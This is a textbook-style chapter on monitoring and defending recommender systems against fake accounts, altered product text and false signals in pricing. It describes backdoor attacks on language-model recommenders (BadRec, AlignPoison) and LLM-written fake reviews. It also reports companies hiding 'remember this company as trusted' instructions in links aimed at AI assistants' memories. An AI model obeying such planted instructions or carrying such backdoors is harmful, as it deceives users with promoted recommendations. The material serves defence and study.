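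## Monitoring a recommender between retrainings

Some fake profiles will get past any detector and into the training data. The shop may still notice them, because a successful attack has to change what the recommender does. Production monitoring looks for that change, even if nobody can yet tell which accounts caused it.

### Where an attack leaves traces

A shop that retrains its recommender every night can count the clicks on each product during the day and check how many come from new accounts. After retraining, it can compare each product's new embedding with the old one. Before deploying the new model, it can run the model on a sample of customers and count how often each product appears in their lists. The shop can also track returns and complaints, but these arrive last, often weeks after the purchase.

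The earliest measurements leave the most time to react but are the hardest to interpret. Twenty-five clicks on a kettle are hard to notice in a day's traffic, even when they are enough to make the kettle look closely related to a popular tent. A successful promotion always changes exposure, the share of recommendation slots that a product occupies, because exposure is the attacker's goal. Embeddings fall between clicks and exposure. They change roughly in proportion to the influence that fake clicks have on the model, and the shop can check them before release.

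### How far an embedding moves

Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, propose a detector that monitors embeddings. It groups customers with similar tastes into clusters, each with its own vector, and processes new ratings in blocks. For each block, it works out what the item's embedding would be if the recommender accepted the new ratings. It then measures the distance from that embedding to the vector of a reference cluster and removes the block if

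$$\|\tilde{U}_g - \hat{V}_j\| > \|\tilde{U}_g - V_j\| + \tau,$$

where $\tilde{U}_g$ is the vector of the reference cluster $g$, $V_j$ is the item's embedding before the new ratings, $\hat{V}_j$ is its embedding after them, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The examples below assume τ = 0.07.

The embedding moves because matrix factorisation fits it to the ratings. With the customers' embeddings held fixed, the usual least-squares formula is

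$$\hat{V}_j = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_u U_u U_u^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_u r_{uj}\, U_u,$$

where the sums run over everyone who rated the item, $U_u$ is the embedding of customer $u$, $r_{uj}$ is her rating, $I$ is the identity matrix, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large.

If every camper has the embedding (1, 0), every reader has (0, 1) and we ignore the penalty, the formula reduces the item's embedding to the campers' average rating followed by the readers' average rating. Suppose 50 campers gave the kettle an average of 2 stars and 50 readers gave it an average of 3, so its embedding is (2, 3). Its distance from the readers' vector is 2.83. Ten fake accounts that resemble campers then give it five stars each. The campers' average rises to 2.5 and the distance to 3.20, an increase of 0.37, so the detector removes the block. Ten genuine campers who gave an average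 of 2.2 stars would have increased the distance by only 0.02.

This method needs no labelled examples of fake profiles, and it works however well each one imitates a real customer. Even if an attacker copies Ana's entire history, the copy must still move the kettle's embedding for the attack to succeed.

The detector relies on genuine ratings barely moving an item's embedding. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), Shams and Leith observe that an item's embedding moves less once it has about 100 genuine ratings. Before that, a single genuine rating can look like an attack. If only five campers had rated the kettle, with an average of 2, one genuine five-star rating would raise the average to 2.5, the same increase that the ten fake ratings caused.

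Shams and Leith tested the detector on data in which many items have long histories. They used two MovieLens datasets that *PORE* also used, with 100,000 and one million ratings, and a dense part of the Netflix data with the 1,000 top films and the 10,000 top users who rated them. They report that the detector works in a range of attack scenarios, including some in which the attacker disguises the fake ratings. But the average film has about 59 ratings in the smaller MovieLens dataset and 270 in the larger one, whereas the average product in the Taobao data from the previous section has about eight clicks. The detector is therefore probably unsuitable for most of a marketplace's catalogue, including the obscure products that are easiest to promote with fake profiles.

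### Attacks that stay under the threshold

This detector can miss small attacks. A single fake five-star rating from a "camper" increases the kettle's distance by 0.04, which is below the threshold. Ten fake ratings on a kettle that already has 500 ratings from campers also stay below the threshold, but they matter little because they barely affect the predictions. Small attacks on obscure products are more serious, because a few accounts can have a large effect and the shop can't lower the threshold without flagging genuine customers.

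The rule also misses attempts to demote a product by lowering its ratings. If the ten fakes give the kettle one star each, the campers' average drops to 1.83 and the embedding moves 0.12 closer to the readers' vector. The inequality only checks whether the distance has grown, so it doesn't flag the change. It would also miss an embedding that moved but stayed the same distance from the reference cluster. Measuring how far the embedding moved in any direction would catch both, though it would also flag a kettle whose ratings fell because of a real defect, such as a loose handle.

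Removing a whole block also discards its genuine ratings. If a block contains 10 fake ratings and 40 genuine ones, the shop loses four genuine ratings for every fake it removes. A competitor could add conspicuous fakes to a product's ratings so that the detector discards the genuine ones with them.

The companion paper suggests two ways to limit the damage. A platform can update customers' embeddings whenever new users arrive but update item embeddings less often, which slows the spread of an attack and leaves time to look for suspicious trends. It can also add dummy ratings to items that a cluster has rarely rated. Fifty dummy ratings of 2 from campers would have held the kettle's average to 2.27 after the attack, instead of 2.5. Both measures slow genuine changes as much as they slow attacks, so a seller who fixed the handle would wait longer for better recommendations.

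### A summary statistic that misses the kettle

Many companies monitor models with the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble the people a scoring model was built on. It compares two distributions:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

For a recommender, $e_i$ could be the share of recommendation slots that product or category $i$ had in a baseline period, and $a_i$ its share today. The PSI is zero if the shares have not changed and grows as they differ more from the baseline. By convention, a value above 0.1 warrants attention and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

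Suppose the kettle goes from 1% of all slots to 3%. Its term in the PSI is 0.02 × ln 3, or about 0.022. The rest of the catalogue, taken together, falls from 99% to 97% and adds only 0.0004. The total is about 0.022, far below the alarm level of 0.1, even though the kettle has gone from 10% of customers' lists to 30% if each customer sees ten products. The kettle would need about 6.3% of the slots, or a place on 63% of the lists, to set off the alarm.

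Counting the kettle's slots gives a very different result. In 100,000 slots, we would expect about 1,000 appearances. If the slots were independent, the standard deviation would be about 31, so 3,000 appearances would be more than 60 standard deviations above the expected number. The PSI also does not account for the amount of data. An increase from one slot in 100 to three could easily be chance, but it has the same PSI of 0.022.

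The PSI can also raise false alarms. With 10,000 equally popular products and 150,000 independent slots a day, random variation alone gives a PSI of about 0.14 from one day to the next. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the products into a few dozen categories, but then the kettle's rise is averaged with the rest of the kitchenware. The PSI is a reasonable check for broad changes, such as a broken data feed that removes half the catalogue, but the shop has to count individual products to detect targeted promotion.

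### Trends, sales and too many alarms

Neither statistic depends on why the kettle became popular. A cold week, a mention by a television chef or a half-price sale could also triple its exposure and produce the same numbers.

A test based on counts alone is also too sensitive on large platforms. In ten million independent slots, a move from 1.00% to 1.01% is more than three standard deviations, but it is too small to justify an alarm. The slots also aren't independent, since one model fills all of them and a small change in an embedding can affect thousands of lists together. It is better to compare a change with how much the product's exposure usually varies between retrainings. If the kettle's daily count typically varies by 200 around an average of 1,000, a jump to 3,000 is ten standard deviations instead of 63, which is still enough for an alarm.

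The next difficulty is the number of products. Shams and Leith's algorithm takes the target item as an input, but a shop doesn't know the target, so it has to test every product. If a shop with the 381,611 products in Taobao's data raised an alarm whenever a count was three standard deviations above its average, random variation would produce about 515 false alarms a night, assuming the counts were normally distributed. To get only one false alarm in ten nights, the shop would have to raise the threshold to about five standard deviations. The kettle's exposure could then double to 2,000 without setting off the alarm. Real counts have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the threshold would have to be higher still.

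Other data can help sort the remaining alarms. The shop can check whether it has put the product on sale. A real trend usually also appears in searches and purchases by established customers, and fake accounts cost more to run if they have to buy things. The shop could also retrain a copy of the model without accounts opened in the past month. If the kettle's rise disappears, new accounts caused it, though they could belong to genuine customers who came through an advertisement.

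### Slow attacks and late evidence

An attacker who expects monitoring can spread the fake ratings out over time. Suppose one fake camper a night gives the kettle five stars. Each rating increases the distance between the kettle's embedding and the readers' vector by about 0.04, which is small enough to pass Shams and Leith's test. If the shop uses each new distance as the baseline for the next test, every later rating passes too, and after ten nights the embedding has moved as far as it did when ten fakes arrived together. The second fake rating exceeds the threshold if the shop keeps the original distance as its baseline.

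With a fixed baseline, genuine changes in taste can also trigger alerts. By July, for example, a comparison with January would flag fans and paddling pools. One compromise is to compare each product with last night, last month and the same season last year, but this triples the number of tests.

Engineers can also add up small deviations over time, a method called a cumulative sum. Suppose fake clicks raise the kettle's average exposure from 1,000 to 1,200 and keep it there. That is a rise of one standard deviation, so a nightly alarm set at five standard deviations will almost never go off. A cumulative sum might add each night's deviation minus an allowance of half a standard deviation, resetting to zero whenever the total turns negative. The kettle's total then grows by half a standard deviation a night on average. If nights vary independently, an alarm level of about 13 standard deviations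 would give roughly one false alarm in ten nights across the 381,611 products, and the kettle would reach it in about four weeks. For a sudden jump to 3,000, the simple nightly count works just as well.

Returns and complaints should help distinguish a bad product from a popular one, but they arrive late. A shop also has to compare orders of the same age. Suppose customers normally return 2% of kettles within a week and 10% within a month. A promoted kettle with a 4% return rate after one week looks good against the monthly figure, but its rate is twice what is normal for that age. With 100 orders, this is four returns instead of two, and at least four would occur by chance about one time in seven. The same rate across 1,000 orders would be convincing, but the attacker would already have made those sales. If the kettle is decent, customers may never complain.

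Confirming that an account is fake can take just as long. If investigators need six weeks, the shop has to wait six weeks to learn whether its detector has become worse.

### From an alarm to a clean model

If the alarm comes before release, the shop can hold back the new model and keep using yesterday's. A one-night delay does little harm. After a week, though, the old model is missing a week of trends and has no embeddings for products listed in that time.

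The shop should meanwhile quarantine the suspicious records, keeping them out of training without deleting them. It can restore them if the alarm was false, and investigators will need them if it wasn't. Quarantine also reduces the damage if a competitor tries to get genuine ratings thrown out.

If the model is already live, the shop can roll back to an earlier one. This works only if the shop has kept earlier models and knows when the attack began. In the attack with one fake rating a night, the previous night's model was already trained on nine of the ten fakes. Rolling back also leaves the fake records in the data, so the next retraining will promote the kettle again unless the shop removes them first.

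Even removing the fake clicks may not be enough if the shop saves time by starting each night's training from the previous night's embeddings. In the earlier example, fake clicks moved the kettle from (0.3, 0.4) to (1.8, 0.4). Deleting those clicks stops them from moving it further, but if training resumes from (1.8, 0.4), the kettle starts with most of its advantage. The shop has to restart from a model trained before the attack, or from random numbers.

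That leaves the genuine customers who clicked on the kettle because the recommender showed it to them. If the shop logs which clicks came from recommendation slots, it can leave out or reduce the weight of the clicks the kettle got from those slots during the attack. This loses a little genuine information, because some of those customers did want a kettle.

All of this is a lot of work if the cause may just be a cold week, so a gentler first response is to cap the kettle's exposure, for instance at twice its usual level, while somebody investigates. The cap gives an attacker much less for his money, and if the trend is real, the seller loses only part of a day's additional attention. Because a mistaken cap does so little harm, the shop can use it on weaker evidence than a rollback would need. A cap also directly imposes the upper limit on a target's exposure that *PORE* left to future work.

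### What TikTok's removal counts measure

The figures platforms publish about fake activity mostly cover how much of it they removed. TikTok, whose feed depends on a recommender, publishes them every quarter. For April to June 2026, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, it removed over 6.2 billion fake likes and 2.7 billion fake followers, along with 190 million comments from fake accounts. It also prevented the creation of more than 352 million fake accounts and blocked over 7.5 billion attempts to inflate follower counts.

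A removal count equals the number of fakes multiplied by the share the platform caught, so the count alone is not enough to calculate either. If TikTok removes 86 million fake accounts, it may have caught 90% of about 96 million and missed about 10 million, or caught half of 172 million and missed 86 million.

The same ambiguity affects changes over time. TikTok's removals of fake accounts almost doubled between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, then fell by about 42% in the next quarter. It removed 77.0 million in the second quarter (HapaKenya, *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement*, 2025), 118 million in the third (ICT Frame, *TikTok Transparency Nepal Report Q3 2025*, 2026), 147.7 million in the fourth (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026) and just over 86 million in the first quarter of 2026 (TikTok, quoted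 by Social Media Today).

Fewer people may have created fake accounts in early 2026. But if the number of fakes stayed the same and TikTok had been catching 90% of them, the fall in removals would mean that it now caught only 52%. TikTok may also have stopped more accounts at registration, leaving fewer to remove later. Something similar could have happened with fake followers in the first half of 2025, when TikTok (2025) reported removing fewer of them but preventing large volumes.

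A change in coverage could also explain part of the fall, though probably only a small part. A separate group took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and publishes its own reports, so the worldwide count may no longer include the US. But the worldwide count had dropped by about 60 million, and *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts the American total for the second quarter at only 14.6 million fake accounts, after what Hutchinson calls a significant increase. He suggests that either spammers are more interested in TikTok or its detection is improving, but a removal count can't distinguish between the two.

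TikTok does report some error rates, but they concern wrongful removals. In its European report for July to December 2025, it stated that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were confirmed as correct, a form of precision, according to Social Media Today. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that TikTok removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and reinstated about 6.3 million, or 3.3%, after appeals. According to the same report, TikTok removed 99.5% of those videos before any user reported them. This figure is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so it excludes videos that nobody caught and doesn't measure recall.

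Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use at all"), argues that the total is also a poor measure of harm. Most removals may be crude spam that automated systems find quickly, while a few dozen carefully prepared accounts can work for months. He cites a network from Kazakhstan in which six profiles had almost 493,000 followers between them. TikTok's reports describe such networks and their audiences, but Antipov finds it hard to tell from them how many people saw the posts before the accounts were blocked, or how long the network went unnoticed. A shop would likewise want to know how many extra lists its kettle appeared on, and for how many nights, before the alarm.

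To estimate what it missed, a platform has to look at activity it didn't remove. For some kinds of content, Meta has reviewers label samples and then calculates prevalence, the share that breaks its rules. If reviewers find 100 violations in a random sample of 100,000 views, the prevalence is 0.1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. The estimate also depends on the reviewers. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

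Fake clicks are harder to label, because a reviewer can recognise nudity by looking at it, whereas a well-disguised fake click looks like a real one. A platform could instead compare two detectors. If one finds 900 fakes, the other finds 600 and they have 540 in common, the first has caught 90% of the fakes the second found. This suggests that there are about 1,000 fakes in total and that both detectors missed 40. The estimate assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. Well-hidden fakes tend to escape both, so the true number is probably higher.

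## Recommenders that read product text and reviews

In most of the experiments so far, the recommender used only data on customer behavior, so a manipulator needed accounts that could click or rate. Newer recommenders also use titles, descriptions and reviews. Sellers write the titles and descriptions, so they can change that text without creating fake profiles.

### Titles, embeddings and codes

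Wang and colleagues point out that reading text helps most with new products, because a recommender that relies on IDs has no information about a product until somebody clicks on it.

If the recommender computes a product's embedding from its text, the seller can change that embedding by rewriting the text. Suppose the title "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" gives the kettle its old embedding of (0.3, 0.4) and a score of 0.8 with Ana. The seller renames it "Camping kettle for tents and stoves", and the embedding becomes (1.5, 0.4). The score rises to 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.2, just above the tent's 3.0. If the shop recomputes embeddings whenever a title changes, campers will see the kettle within minutes, without retraining. The new title helps everyone if the kettle really is made for camping. It is manipulation only if it misleads, which the embedding can't show because it is the same either way.

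In other systems, the language model makes the recommendation itself. It receives the titles a customer has clicked on and a list of candidates, then writes the title it recommends. Wang and colleagues consider these recommenders especially vulnerable to altered text. Attackers can also use a language model to write the text. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) mentions an earlier attack, TextSimu, which generates descriptions that imitate those of popular products.

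Generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec produce a short code instead of a title. The platform computes each product's code from its text or images, so similar products often have similar codes. In an example from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, a digital angle gauge has the code 104-196-253 and a digital caliper has 104-186-66. The recommender generates the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ one at a time, given the customer's history $H$:

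$$P(a,b,c \mid H) = P(a \mid H)\,P(b \mid a,H)\,P(c \mid a,b,H).$$

If the numbers in a product's code have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, multiplying them gives the product a probability of 0.1. The program keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step, so a product with an unlikely first number drops out early, even if the rest of its code fits well. A new title affects this kind of recommender only if the platform computes a new code from it.

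### Generated reviews

Reviews differ from titles because a manipulator still needs accounts to post them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, tested fake profiles whose ratings came with reviews written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The attack, RAGAN, assumes the attacker can see the platform's ratings and reviews but doesn't know which recommender the platform uses.

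The attackers added about 43 fake accounts, equal to 3% of customers, to a set of Amazon ratings of musical instruments with 1,429 customers and 900 products. With weighted matrix factorisation, the target product then appeared in the top ten for 63% of the customers who hadn't already rated it, compared with 48% for the best attack without reviews. With LightGCN, the attack with reviews reached 26% and the best attack without them reached 15%.

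Neither of these recommenders reads reviews, so the text could only affect them indirectly. It helped the attacker choose better ratings, because RAGAN refines its profiles against a practice recommender that does read reviews. A shop can therefore be vulnerable to this attack even if its own recommender ignores text.

DeepCoNN, which reads reviews, did not recommend the target to anyone before the attack. Adding fake accounts equal to 0.5% of customers, about seven in all, raised the hit ratio to 33%. An older attack by the same group, which used reviews from the much weaker GPT-2, reached 12%. With 3% fake accounts the gap was smaller, at 56% for the newer attack and 40% for the older one, so well-written reviews seem to help most when the attacker has few accounts. The effect was much weaker on a sample of 1,599 Yelp users, where the newer attack reached 8% with eight accounts and the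 older one reached 5%.

The evidence that these fakes are hard to detect is weak. Yang and colleagues plotted the fake and real profiles using representations from the attack's own detector, which the attack had learned to fool, and found that the two groups overlapped. They also found that RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than the older attack's, meaning that a language model could predict the text more easily. But one would expect a language model to predict another model's writing well, and very predictable text can itself be a sign of a machine author. The researchers ran no independent detector, arguing that existing ones rely mainly on ratings. RAGAN's profiles contain ratings too, so a test would still have been informative.

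### Customers with plausible ages and jobs

Some recommenders also use details that customers give about themselves, such as age and occupation. A fake profile without these details would stand out and would probably have less effect. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) therefore copy them from real users and generate ratings to match.

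In one experiment, 50 fake users were added to the MovieLens dataset of 943 users, an increase of over 5%, to promote five films. None of these films had been in any user's top five recommendations. The most successful attack put one of them in the top five for 61% of users who hadn't rated it, compared with 30% for an older method that Wang and Du had adapted to handle attributes.

They tested two detectors. The first, the 2015 method *Catch the Black Sheep*, had also failed against IndirectAD. It found 18% of the fakes in the most successful attack, and 16% of its flags were correct. This is better than chance, since fakes made up only 5% of accounts, but too inaccurate to be useful. The second looks for unusual values in the ratings and attributes. Its area under the curve was only 0.26, so it rated the fakes as less suspicious than most real users.

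The attack's success depends heavily on how the recommender handles attributes. On a second dataset of 604 users, it reached 41% of users with one variant of a neural recommender and 0.3%, or about two people, with another. When Wang and Du removed the attributes and tested the same profiles on recommenders that use only ratings, the attack failed. Even against a vulnerable recommender, it sometimes worked only at certain points in the attacker's training. An attacker who doesn't know how the platform uses ages and occupations may gain nothing from inventing them.

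### AlignPoison and the product clicked just before

*AlignPoison* attacks recommenders that generate product codes. The attacker can't edit product text, so the attack needs fake accounts. It tries to promote a target product only to people who have just clicked on a particular popular product, which Zhang and colleagues call the trigger. Each fake account's click history ends with the trigger followed by the target, so the recommender learns to generate the target's code after the trigger's. The attacker uses the platform's public recommendations to choose the earlier clicks.

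The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target's top-ten hit ratio among test histories that ended with the trigger. Industrial and Office are sets of Amazon products, and MicroLens contains short videos. In the simple attack, the clicks before the trigger are random.

| Data | Simple attack, 0.5% fakes | *AlignPoison*, 0.5% fakes | Simple attack, 1% fakes | *AlignPoison*, 1% fakes |
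|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect comes from the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues left it out and added 1% fake users who clicked on random products and then the target, the hit ratio rose by only 0.0 to 1.3 points. Choosing the earlier clicks carefully helped a lot when there were few fake users, but on the Office dataset the simple attack, which skips this step, did almost as well once they reached 1%. Defenders should therefore worry about the simple attack too, since it needs no queries to the recommender.

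These figures cover only people who have just clicked on the trigger. If they make up 0.1% of a shop's customers, a rise of 52 percentage points adds the target to only about 0.05% of all lists. The recommender's accuracy for everyone else barely changed in the tests. A shop that counts only each product's total exposure could easily miss the attack. Counting exposure separately for customers who have just clicked on each of 1,000 popular products would require 380 million counts for a catalogue of Taobao's size.

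*Catch the Black Sheep* did no better than chance here. When Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes. They also tried a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the recommender's internal representations, but it distinguished *AlignPoison*'s fakes from real users less well than it did bandwagon fakes. They leave a systematic study of defences to others.

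Watching which products appear together, as Mao and colleagues suggested, might work better. If 0.5% of 100,000 histories were fake, about 500 would end with the same two products, which would probably stand out unless the attacker spread the fakes over many triggers.

### A secret word in the title

Ning and colleagues study an attack called BadRec, which combines fake accounts with altered text. The attacker adds a trigger to several product titles, such as a string of characters, a word or a short phrase, and creates fake users who pick those products. The recommender learns to recommend any product whose title contains the trigger, regardless of the customer's tastes. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input activates. Ning and colleagues imagine a dishonest employee who plants the backdoor and sells the trigger to merchants, who would then only have to edit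 their titles.

When 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the recommender chose the marked product in 96% to 100% of test cases, compared with at most 7% normally. Accuracy on unmarked titles didn't fall, so routine accuracy checks wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The recommender picked from a supplied list of candidates, which made the attack easier. In a real shop, the product would first have to get onto that list.

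### How P-Scanner learns to spot altered titles

Ning and colleagues' defence, P-Scanner, is a language model that checks titles before they reach the recommender. It outputs yes or no to indicate whether a title contains something that doesn't belong. They first tried an untuned model, but it flagged so many clean titles that recommendations became much worse, so they trained one on examples.

A program leaves some clean Netflix titles unchanged, adds one random token (a word or part of a word) to others, and adds three to six to the rest. A second language model, the agent, rewrites the random tokens into more natural phrases. The scanner learns to separate the altered titles from the clean ones. Its training starts with the random tokens, which are easy to spot, and gradually includes a larger share of rewritten phrases.

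The agent then learns from the scanner's mistakes by minimising

$$\sum_i s_i\,\mathcal{L}_\Phi(\hat t_i \mid \bar t_i),$$

where $\bar t_i$ is the random starting text, $\hat t_i$ is the rewritten phrase, and $\mathcal{L}_\Phi$ is small when the agent is likely to write that phrase. The sign $s_i$ is 1 if the scanner judged the title wrongly and −1 if it judged correctly. Minimising the sum makes the agent write more phrases like the ones that fooled the scanner and fewer like the ones it caught. The scanner trains on the new phrases, and the two steps repeat.

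This is adversarial training applied to a detector. The agent searches for wording that gets past the scanner, much as APR searches for the most damaging change in the embeddings. The recommender doesn't change, so any marked title that the scanner misses can still activate the backdoor.

The table gives percentages before and after adding the scanner, for markers at the end of the title or at a random position. The last column shows how often the recommender with the one-word backdoor chose correctly on clean titles. The items are musicians in LastFM, films in MovieLens and video games in Steam.

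| Data and position | Attack success, character marker | Attack success, one-word marker | Correct on clean titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, end | 99.2 → 0.0 | 99.2 → 51.7 | 50.8 → 45.5 |
| LastFM, random | 100.0 → 0.0 | 98.4 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 45.1 |
| MovieLens, end | 95.7 → 0.0 | 98.9 → 31.9 | 47.4 → 46.3 |
| MovieLens, random | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 14.7 | 47.4 → 42.1 |
| Steam, end | 99.5 → 0.0 | 99.6 → 25.0 | 46.5 → 42.8 |
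| Steam, random | 99.5 → 0.1 | 99.5 → 14.9 | 43.4 → 40.6 |

P-Scanner stopped the character markers almost completely but missed many single words, probably because an extra word can look like part of a real title. Longer phrases were easier to detect, and their success rate on LastFM and MovieLens fell to 0–9%.

The alternatives to P-Scanner did worse. Instructing the recommender to watch for altered titles had almost no effect. Having a language model rewrite every title removed most character markers, but one-word markers still worked in 43% to 86% of cases. Rewriting also reduced accuracy more than P-Scanner did.

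The contribution of the adversarial rounds is less clear. Ning and colleagues also trained a scanner on random tokens alone, without the agent. Against character markers at random positions, it scored slightly better than the full P-Scanner on two of the three datasets, although they report that the full version outperformed all variants. Training on random tokens may be enough to detect such an obvious marker. The agent should matter more for markers that read naturally, which are also the ones an adaptive attacker would choose. The tests used preset markers rather than ones chosen to evade the scanner.

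### Honest titles that look altered

The last column of the table shows a loss in recommendation performance in every row, although Ning and colleagues report that P-Scanner maintains it. Judging by the steps between the percentages, the LastFM and MovieLens results rest on only about 120 and 95 test cases, so the Steam results, with nearly 1,200, are the most reliable. On Steam, the recommender lost 5% to 8% of its correct recommendations, depending on the kind of marker and its position, most likely because the scanner removed the right product from the list by mistake.

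If P-Scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the 381,611 products in Taobao's data, it would remove about 19,000 legitimate products, and the error rate could be higher in a real shop. The tests used the names of films, musicians and games, which rarely contain advertising, whereas marketplace titles are more like "Kettle Electric 1.7L Fast Boil Cordless Gift for Mum". P-Scanner relies on titles being coherent, and this one reads like a list of unrelated words. Training P-Scanner on the shop's own titles would make it treat such wording as normal, but it could then miss a marker such as "Gift".

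Wang and colleagues also describe a defence called RewriteDetection, which splits a product's text into two parts and has a language model judge whether another language model maliciously modified the text. It has a similar difficulty, because many honest sellers presumably use language models to write their descriptions, which makes signs of machine writing weak evidence of manipulation.

A shop can reduce the harm from mistaken flags by keeping flagged products listed and ranking them by a plain title, made from the brand, product type and size, until somebody has checked the original. A flagged kettle would lose the benefit of "Fast Boil" in its title for a day or two but would still appear for people who want a kettle.

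### Companies that write to assistants' memories

The attacks described so far in this section took place in experiments, but Microsoft (2026) found companies trying something related in practice. Some AI assistants store facts and preferences for use in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to assistants in email traffic and found 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The links often sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, but they also contained instructions to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Some included whole passages of marketing copy.

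Microsoft reported that all 31 were real businesses and that at least one sold security products. It traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as a way to get cited more often by AI systems. This is good evidence that ordinary companies will manipulate a recommendation if it is cheap and they see it as marketing.

The report is weaker evidence that the method works. Microsoft didn't measure how often assistants stored the instructions or whether the instructions changed later recommendations. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It calls the practice widespread but doesn't say how many links it examined, so the 31 companies could be a large or a tiny share. Most of its printed examples come from websites seeking citations, not from shops promoting a product.

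These instructions change what one person's assistant has stored, not a shop's recommender, and no shop can see that change. Microsoft's defences include filtering for known patterns, separating the user's own instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete memories. Microsoft also suggests that companies search links for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". Such a search would also flag a harmless request to cite a page's sources, and would miss an instruction that used different words.

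### Which defences still work for text

Methods that look for fake accounts still apply to generated reviews and to *AlignPoison*, because both need accounts. A fluent review doesn't change the account's opening date, its posting speed or which other accounts rated the same products. LoRec, which uses a language model to judge shopping histories, may also apply, though nobody seems to have tested it on these attacks. None of these methods helps when a seller edits their own product's title, because the accounts that click on the product are all genuine. *PORE*'s guarantee doesn't apply either, since it limits the effect of added accounts, not altered text.

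Training a recommender to tolerate perturbed embeddings might help with minor edits, but a rewritten title, like a batch of fake clicks, can move an embedding too far for this training to help. The shop can still use Shams and Leith's idea of measuring how far an embedding moves. It can compute the embedding of a new title before publishing it and hold back edits that move the product into a very different group. This would catch a kettle whose new title makes it resemble camping gear, but it would also hold back the edit if the seller were correcting a mistake. It wouldn't help with a new product, which has no earlier embedding to compare.

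Exposure counts and caps also work against text manipulation, because they depend on how much exposure a product gets, however it got it. They have to run during the day, because an edit can take effect without any retraining. The cause is also much easier to find than with fake clicks. If the kettle's exposure triples ten minutes after a new title goes live, the shop can restore the old title and see whether exposure falls. If the recommender has also trained on the altered text, as in BadRec, restoring the title stops that seller, but anyone else who knows the marker can still use the backdoor until the shop retrains on clean data.

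## Learning prices when some buyers give false signals

Because a pricing model gets only one yes or no per customer, a single false answer can permanently steer it away from the right price. Several theoretical papers study how much revenue a seller can lose to false answers if it never learns which ones were false. Like adversarial training, their methods don't try to identify the buyers who lied.

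### One false refusal

Suppose every customer would pay up to £70 for a kettle, but the shop knows only that this limit is between £0 and £100. The shop can find it by binary search. It first posts a price of £50. If a customer buys, the limit is at least £50, and if the customer refuses, it is lower. Each response halves the range, so 20 responses narrow it to about a hundredth of a penny.

Now the first customer refuses £50, although she would have paid £70. The shop rules out £50 and everything above it, then posts £25, £37.50, £43.75 and so on, approaching £50. It loses at least £20 on each sale, or about £20 million over a million customers. Its records look normal because every later customer buys.

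A false purchase can cost the shop even more. If a fake account buys at £75, the shop searches for a price between £75 and £100, where no genuine customer will buy, and it loses the full £70 every time. But staff would soon notice that the kettle had stopped selling, whereas they would take steady sales at £49.99 as a sign that the pricing was working.

### Regret, and the number of false answers

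Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, measure the loss as regret:

$$R_T = T v^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\mathbb{I}[p_t \le v^*],$$

where $T$ is the number of customers, or rounds, $v^*$ is the valuation they all share, and $p_t$ is the price in round $t$. Prices run from 0 to 1, so one unit of regret is £100 in the kettle example. $C$ is an upper limit on the number of corrupted rounds, those with a false answer. The formula counts a sale whenever the price is at or below the valuation, so a shop that also loses the sale when a customer falsely refuses can lose up to $C$ further valuations.

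Algorithms that don't randomise, at least, can't avoid some loss in proportion to $C$. Suppose the maximum price is £100, the valuation is either £33.33 or £66.67, and an attacker makes the answers fit the lower figure for the first $C$ rounds. A price above £33.33 sells nothing if the valuation is £33.33, and a price at or below £33.33 gives up at least £33.33 if the valuation is £66.67. The losses in the two cases add up to at least £33.33 per round, so in one of them the shop loses an average of at least £16.67 per round over those $C$ rounds.

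### A penny too high

In pricing, guessing slightly too high is much worse than guessing slightly too low, whereas in an ordinary search for a number the two errors are equally bad. A seller who asks a penny too much loses the whole £70 sale, while one who asks a penny too little loses only a penny.

Kleinberg and Leighton's 2003 method for honest buyers therefore avoids refusals. It raises the price in small steps until a customer refuses, then continues from the last accepted price in much smaller steps. After a sale at £50, it might try £75, which the customer refuses, then sell at £56.25, £62.50 and £68.75. With steps of 39p, it then sells at £69.14, £69.53 and £69.92 and meets its second refusal at £70.31, which locates the valuation to within 39p. The regret grows only as log log T, which is about 4 for a million customers. With binary search it grows as log T, which is about 20.

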